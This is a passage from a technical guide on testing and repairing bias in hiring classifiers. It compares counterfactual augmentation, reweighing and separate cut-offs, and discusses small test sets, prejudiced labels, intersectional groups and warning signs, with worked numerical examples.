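7. Repeat the comparison on any records whose labels independent reviewers have checked.

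In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set the separate cut-off by holding back 20% of the training records and training on the rest. They measured what share of the privileged group the model accepted among the held-back records, then chose the cut-off that accepted the same share of the unprivileged group. If the record came from wrongful rejections, the original model accepts the 60% of men who are qualified and no women. The new cut-off for women would fall to 0.42, the score of qualified women, and the model would accept all 60 of them. A full set of flipped copies produces the same yes-or-no decisions, but the separate cut-off needs no synthetic data. Its drawback is legal, because the firm would be using each applicant's sex when deciding.

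Reweighing is also a strong baseline. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of weights on 11 datasets: equal weights, the weights of Kamiran and Calders, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines its best candidates. The evolved weights helped most when the goal was to reduce the parity gap, and their advantage depended strongly on which fairness measure the search used. A developer should therefore choose the measure before the test, because that choice may determine which method performs best. The final trade-off curves were also drawn from test scores, which may overstate the performance of a method that gets many attempts.

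Testing for proxies at the same time is worthwhile. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a test that works like the proxy score of Ceccon and colleagues. The developer should run it on the real records, because flipping hides the proxies in the augmented ones.

### How much a small test set can show

If the firm sets aside 30% of its 200 records for testing, the test set contains 60 people, including 18 hired men and 9 hired women. Even if a model accepts hired men and hired women at the same 80% rate, the measured equal opportunity gap would have a standard error of 0.16, so a gap of that size would be weak evidence of bias.

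Confidence intervals quantify this uncertainty, and *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* constructs them for the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates. The firm's ratio is 0.5. For all 200 records, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.70, which is entirely below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With the same rates among the 60 test applicants, the interval would be 0.27 to 0.93, so the firm could not tell whether the true ratio was above or below 0.8.

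Repeating the split makes the results depend less on which people land in the test set, but it doesn't add new people to the data. The 20 test sets overlap heavily, so a significance test that treats them as 20 independent experiments will overstate the certainty that the results apply to new applicants. Such a test can only establish that a method reliably changes the results on this dataset.

Combined groups, such as Black women, need their own rows in the report. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 50 white men, 30 of 50 Black men, 30 of 50 white women and 20 of 50 Black women. Men and women then have the same acceptance rate, 50%, and so do Black and white people, but the model accepts only 40% of Black women. An augmentation that balanced sex and race separately would have nothing to correct in this data.

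The usual summary for combined groups is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which grows with the number of groups even when the model treats everyone alike. For groups of 50 people whose true acceptance rate is 0.5, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.08 between two groups, 0.15 between the highest and lowest of four, and 0.20 between the highest and lowest of eight. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that measures with this kind of statistical bias can lead to serious mistakes. One remedy is to shuffle the test applicants' group memberships at random many times, recalculate the difference each time, and check whether the real difference is larger than the shuffled ones.

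### When the test labels are prejudiced

Even when real records are held out for testing, the hardest problem is that the same managers labelled both the training and test records. If they wrongly rejected women, a model that accepts those women looks less accurate on the test. Sharma (2026), in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, cites several earlier papers that attribute the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy to biased data or to testing on imperfect data.

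The developer can calculate how many rejections must have been wrong because of prejudice for the augmented model to be more accurate than the original. In the record left by wrongful rejections, the two models disagree only about the 60 qualified women, all of whom the original model rejects and the augmented model accepts. The managers hired 25 of them and rejected 35, so the original model matches ten more decisions and looks five percentage points more accurate. If *k* of the 35 rejections were wrong, the augmented model is right about 25 + *k* women and the original about 35 − *k*, so the augmented model is more accurate whenever *k* is greater than 5.

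That makes the review of old applications much easier, because the reviewers only have to find out whether the managers were wrong about more than one in seven of these women, rather than estimate the exact amount of prejudice. If the managers were wrong about five of the 35, reviewers who read 14 of the files would miss all five mistakes only about 6% of the time. So if they would not overturn any of those 14 rejections, the firm has fairly good evidence for the original model.

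Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also object to random test sets in *Whence Is A Model Fair*, because a test set drawn from biased training data is probably biased too. They test on matched people instead. They predict a probability for everyone in the test set, then keep pairs of people with similar probabilities and opposite protected attributes. In the Adult data, this kept 19% of the test set. The average odds gap between men and women was 0.08 in the whole test set and 0.02 among the matched people. The equal opportunity gap fell from 0.23 to 0.03, and the parity gap fell from 0.19 to zero.

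These results provide little evidence about whether the model is fair. The parity gap fell to zero in all eight comparisons, as one would expect after pairing people with similar predicted outcomes, and the average odds gap rose in three. Peng and colleagues think the unmatched people are more likely to be victims of discrimination, so dropping them from the test would hide the problem. Their other proposal is more useful. They plot the measured gap against the share of unmatched people in the test set, which shows how far the result depends on who future applicants are.

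### Adding known bias and testing on clean data

Another way around prejudiced labels is to create the prejudice deliberately. The developer starts with data treated as sound, damages only the training part, applies a repair, and checks whether the model does well on the undamaged test part. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, did this with the Adult, Compas, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets and one synthetic dataset. (The first author is Mohit Sharma, not the Shubham Sharma who proposed flipped copies.)

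They damaged the data in three ways:

- They kept only some of the unprivileged people with favourable labels, from all of them down to 10%.
- They kept only some of the unprivileged people with unfavourable labels, over the same range.
- They changed favourable labels in the unprivileged group to unfavourable ones, with a probability from 0 to 90%.

Combining the first two in every possible way gave 100 versions of each dataset, and the third gave ten more. Every experiment was run five times, with a range of methods that alter the data, the learning algorithm or the final decisions.

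Many of the methods got worse as the damage grew, and some ended up both less fair and less accurate than logistic regression without fairness correction. Three held up under all three kinds of damage: the reweighing of Kamiran and Calders, an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the weights, and exponentiated gradient reduction, which turns a fairness requirement into a series of weighted training problems. When the first two kinds of damage occurred together, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction left smaller gaps than plain reweighing. A method that adjusts finished decisions to equalise error rates also kept its gaps steady, except on German Credit.

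Reweighing provably has bounded error even when most of one group-label cell is missing, but the bound is too loose to help a small firm. It depends on the ratio between the smallest and largest cells, which for the firm is 30/70. At that ratio, the bound is about 200 times the best possible error.

Sharma's thesis gives a theoretical reason to find these differences surprising. In principle, altering the data, weighting the errors or moving the cut-off can each produce the best possible fair rule, so the three approaches should be equivalent. In simulations with injected bias, their results differed, and some did not always reduce unfairness.

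None of these experiments included flipped copies, but the firm can make the comparison on paper. It starts with an invented pool in which men and women deserve to be hired equally often, and 83% of qualified people of either sex deserve it. It then damages the women's records in each of the three ways. Each entry below gives the score for qualified women, then for qualified men, from a model that uses sex and qualification.

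| Damage to the women's records | No repair | All flipped copies | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of every 105 hired women missing | 0.59, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| 30 of every 40 rejected women missing | 0.95, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Half of deserving women marked as rejected | 0.42, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.73 |

The two repairs work equally well when people are missing from the data, although neither recovers the correct score of 0.83. With prejudiced labels, reweighing leaves the men ahead, so a firm that filled 60 posts from the top of the ranking would still hire only men. Flipping does better in this case only because the example contains no proxies. Adding a column for the women's league would cancel the benefit of flipping but not that of reweighing.

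Sharma, Deshpande and Shah also cite Blum and Stangl (2019), who prove that, in their model of biased data, the most accurate classifier with no equal opportunity gap on the damaged records is also the most accurate on undamaged data. The same is true in the firm's example. Among simple rules based on sex and qualification, the best one with equal true positive rates accepts every qualified person, and that rule also best matches who deserved to be hired.

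Injected bias is simpler than real bias because it depends only on group and label. The test sets were also only relatively clean. Sharma and his co-authors kept the original labels, so any prejudice already in the Adult or Compas records remained. These experiments are best for ruling methods out, since a method that fails against a known amount of bias the developer injected will probably also fail against bias nobody has measured.

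### What small and unbalanced samples do to the gap

Developers often try an augmentation on a small pilot sample first, which can make a discriminatory dataset look harmless. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) trained models on samples of increasing size, starting at ten records, with 30 samples at each size. They tested the models on a set the size of the whole population. To make the effect easy to see, they also built extremely discriminatory versions of the data, such as an Adult dataset in which 90% of men and 10% of women had the favourable outcome.

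On this data, models trained on small samples discriminated less than models trained on large ones, because a model needs enough records to learn that sex predicts the outcome. The contribution of sex to the predictions rose with the sample size. The distortion reached 0.38 in the most extreme version and was close to zero when both groups had the favourable outcome equally often. A firm with a promising pilot model could therefore see the gap between the sexes grow after retraining on all its records.

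Unequal group sizes had a similar effect. With 1,000 training records and only a tiny share from one group, models trained on highly discriminatory data again showed less discrimination than models trained on a balanced mixture. When the original data was fair, the imbalance instead created a gap between the groups.

Zhioua and colleagues recommend measures that combine both kinds of error, such as the difference between groups in overall error rate or in ranking accuracy, because these hardly changed with sample size. I think this advice is risky. In the version of Adult just described, a model that accepts every man and rejects every woman is wrong for about 10% of each group and has a ranking accuracy of 0.5 for both, so both differences are zero. The measures can be stable because they don't detect the discrimination, so each group's true and false positive rates should appear beside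 them.

In the same study, reweighing barely helped with small samples, but the gap approached zero as the sample grew. Reweighing also worked well even when one group was very small. GerryFair, an in-processing method that builds fairness constraints into training, made discrimination worse when one group was extremely rare.

They then simulated collecting more data. On the Dutch census, they kept 100 men in the training set and increased the number of women from 2 to 100, with 50 random samples at each size. When they chose the additional women at random, discrimination increased on every measure except ranking accuracy as the groups became more equal in size. The same happened when they added men to a fixed set of 100 women. When they added only women with the favourable outcome, discrimination fell.

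This agrees with the earlier calculation that adding women in their recorded proportions lowers their scores. But sex became more important to the model's predictions in all three experiments, including the selective one that narrowed the gap. Selective addition may offset the existing penalty for being a woman by adding a bonus. The developer would need to compare equally qualified men and women to find out.

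### Who gains and who loses

A gap between groups can close because the unprivileged group does better or because the privileged group does worse. Earlier research on images and text found "levelling down", in which fairness methods lowered performance for everyone, and most for the privileged group. To see whether the same happens with tabular data, Chen and colleagues tested eight methods on five datasets with four types of model. This made 32 tasks with one protected attribute each, and they used 20 random splits for each task.

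Two of the methods resemble augmentation. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records until the combinations of group and label are balanced, and removes records whose labels look biased. MirrorFair builds a counterfactual version of the dataset, trains one model on each version and combines their predictions. The table shows in how many of the 32 tasks each method significantly raised or lowered a rate, with reweighing for comparison.

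| Rate | Reweighing: raised, lowered | Fair-SMOTE: raised, lowered | MirrorFair: raised, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, privileged | 0, 22 | 8, 20 | 2, 15 |
| Acceptance, unprivileged | 21, 0 | 24, 0 | 28, 2 |
| True positives, privileged | 0, 20 | 9, 21 | 2, 13 |
| True positives, unprivileged | 18, 0 | 21, 0 | 28, 2 |

The methods usually helped the unprivileged group and somewhat hurt the privileged group, rather than making both worse off. The researchers call this pattern zero-sum, although the average changes were not strictly so. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's acceptance rate from 0.348 to 0.397 and lowered the privileged group's from 0.489 to 0.462. MirrorFair lowered the privileged group's rate only to 0.474 and raised overall acceptance by 0.023.

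The average gap can hide changes in each group's true positive rate. Under Fair-SMOTE, the unprivileged group's rate rose from 0.605 to 0.687 and the privileged group's fell from 0.704 to 0.669, so the unprivileged group ended up with the slightly higher rate. If the labels are sound, the model missed a larger share of deserving people in the privileged group. But if the labels come from managers who hired men too readily, part of that drop is the correction the developer wanted.

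False positives are harder to interpret. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's false positive rate from 0.229 to 0.279. Chen and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since the people wrongly classified as positive receive the favourable outcome. That view is reasonable when the outcome is a job the person could learn to do, but a loan the borrower cannot repay may do lasting harm.

The pattern also held for combined groups. Across 12 tasks that divided people by two attributes at once, Fair-SMOTE raised the least favoured group's acceptance rate in ten and never lowered it. It lowered the most favoured group's rate in eight and raised it in four. MirrorFair raised the least favoured group's rate in all 12. Results for the groups in between were mixed. MirrorFair lowered the second most favoured group's rate in five tasks and raised it in four. Chen's earlier research found that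 reducing bias along one attribute can worsen it along another, which is another reason to report every combination.

To avoid making the privileged group worse off, Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Privileged people did better than under ordinary MirrorFair in 19 of the 32 tasks, and overall acceptance rose by a further 0.01. The parity gap was larger in 16 tasks because the privileged group kept its advantage. This variant may suit decisions without a fixed quota, such as a training offer open to anyone who qualifies. It cannot work for a firm with 60 posts, where hiring one more woman means hiring one fewer man. It also again uses the protected attribute to make the decision.

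The other comparison was with the separate cut-off from the test procedure. It gave a smaller parity gap than MirrorFair in 19 tasks, but the researchers set it aside because its accuracy was lower in 24. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, however, so the lower figures don't show whether the cut-off's decisions were worse.

### Unfair models from fair data

Balancing the data and correcting every label does not guarantee a fair model. In *Unfair AI*, Haider, Clifton and Zhou (2022) created 10,000 artificial college applicants, with equal numbers in each group, equal shares of favourable outcomes and no labelling errors. Test scores predicted success for the privileged group and grades predicted it for the unprivileged group, but grades were the noisier predictor. When a quarter of applicants deserved admission, the best separate model for each group was 99.6% accurate for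 the privileged group and 87.4% accurate for the unprivileged group.

They then trained one model for both groups, without group membership as an input. When a quarter of each group deserved admission, the model admitted 21.1% of the privileged group and 15.4% of the unprivileged group. When three-quarters deserved it, the model admitted 78.3% of the privileged group and 85.6% of the unprivileged group. But it also admitted 61.3% of the unprivileged applicants who would fail, compared with 13.6% of the privileged applicants who would fail. Admitted students who fail might leave with debts and no degree. When both features were equally informative, the gaps nearly vanished.

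The disparity was worse under competition. When a quarter of applicants were deserving but there were places for only a tenth, the model admitted 14.9% of the privileged group and 5.1% of the unprivileged group. To see why, suppose half of all men and half of all women can do a job, and half of each sex passes a test. The test suits men better, so 90% of the men who pass can do the job, compared with only 70% of the women who pass. If the model can infer sex, it scores the men who passed 0.9 and the women who passed 0.7, and a firm with few posts will fill them all with men. Every label is correct and the groups are balanced, so flipped copies or reweighing would not move women much higher in the ranking without making it less accurate.

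Haider and colleagues also used SMOTE to balance the Compas data so that white and African American defendants had equal shares of favourable labels, which had originally differed by 14 percentage points. With half the labels favourable, the model still predicted the favourable outcome for 62.4% of white defendants and 41.6% of African American defendants.

A model that is too simple can cause a similar problem. Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, show that its errors can average close to zero across the whole population but still differ between groups, even when the data are unbiased. Suppose performance rises quickly early in a career and then levels off, and a developer fits a straight line to it. The line will underrate people in mid-career and overrate those at either end. If most women are in mid-career, the model will underrate women on average.

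In such cases the developer needs a better model or better features, such as a work sample that predicts women's performance as well as the test predicts men's. A simple way to detect the problem is to compare how accurately the model ranks people within each group, provided the labels are sound.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes in the training data but hardly changes for real people | Proxies, or a model that can tell synthetic records from real ones | Check how well the other features predict the protected attribute in real records; try reweighing, or train on synthetic and real data in separate stages |
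| Accuracy falls as the gap closes | Prejudiced test labels, or a real loss of accuracy | Calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to reverse the verdict, then have independent reviewers check a sample |
| The gap vanishes and accuracy is close to that of always giving the commonest answer | The model has stopped distinguishing between people | Report balanced accuracy and each group's true and false positive rates |
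| Accuracy rises sharply after augmentation | Synthetic or near-duplicate records in the test set, or a test set with the hard cases removed | Split the real records again before augmenting, and test on all the held-out people |
| The gap changes sign from one split to the next | Too few test records in some group-label cell | Report intervals, and find more test records before drawing a conclusion |
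| The gap grows when the firm retrains on more data | The pilot sample was too small for the model to learn the discrimination | Judge the repair on a model trained with all the records |
| The gap grows when the firm adds real records of the unprivileged group | The new records carry the same prejudice | Stop adding at random, and check the labels |
| Men and women do equally well, and so do racial groups, but Black women do badly | The developer balanced one attribute at a time | Define the cells by combinations of attributes, using weights where a cell is small |
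| The gap closes mainly because fewer deserving people in the privileged group succeed | The repair adds too much, or moves the cut-off too far | Try smaller amounts on the validation records, and report both groups' rates |
| The labels are sound and balanced, but scarce places still go to one group | The features predict better for that group, or the model is too simple | Compare accuracy within each group, and look for features that work for the other |
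| Reweighing or a separate cut-off does as well | The synthetic records add nothing | Use the simpler method, after checking whether the law permits it |
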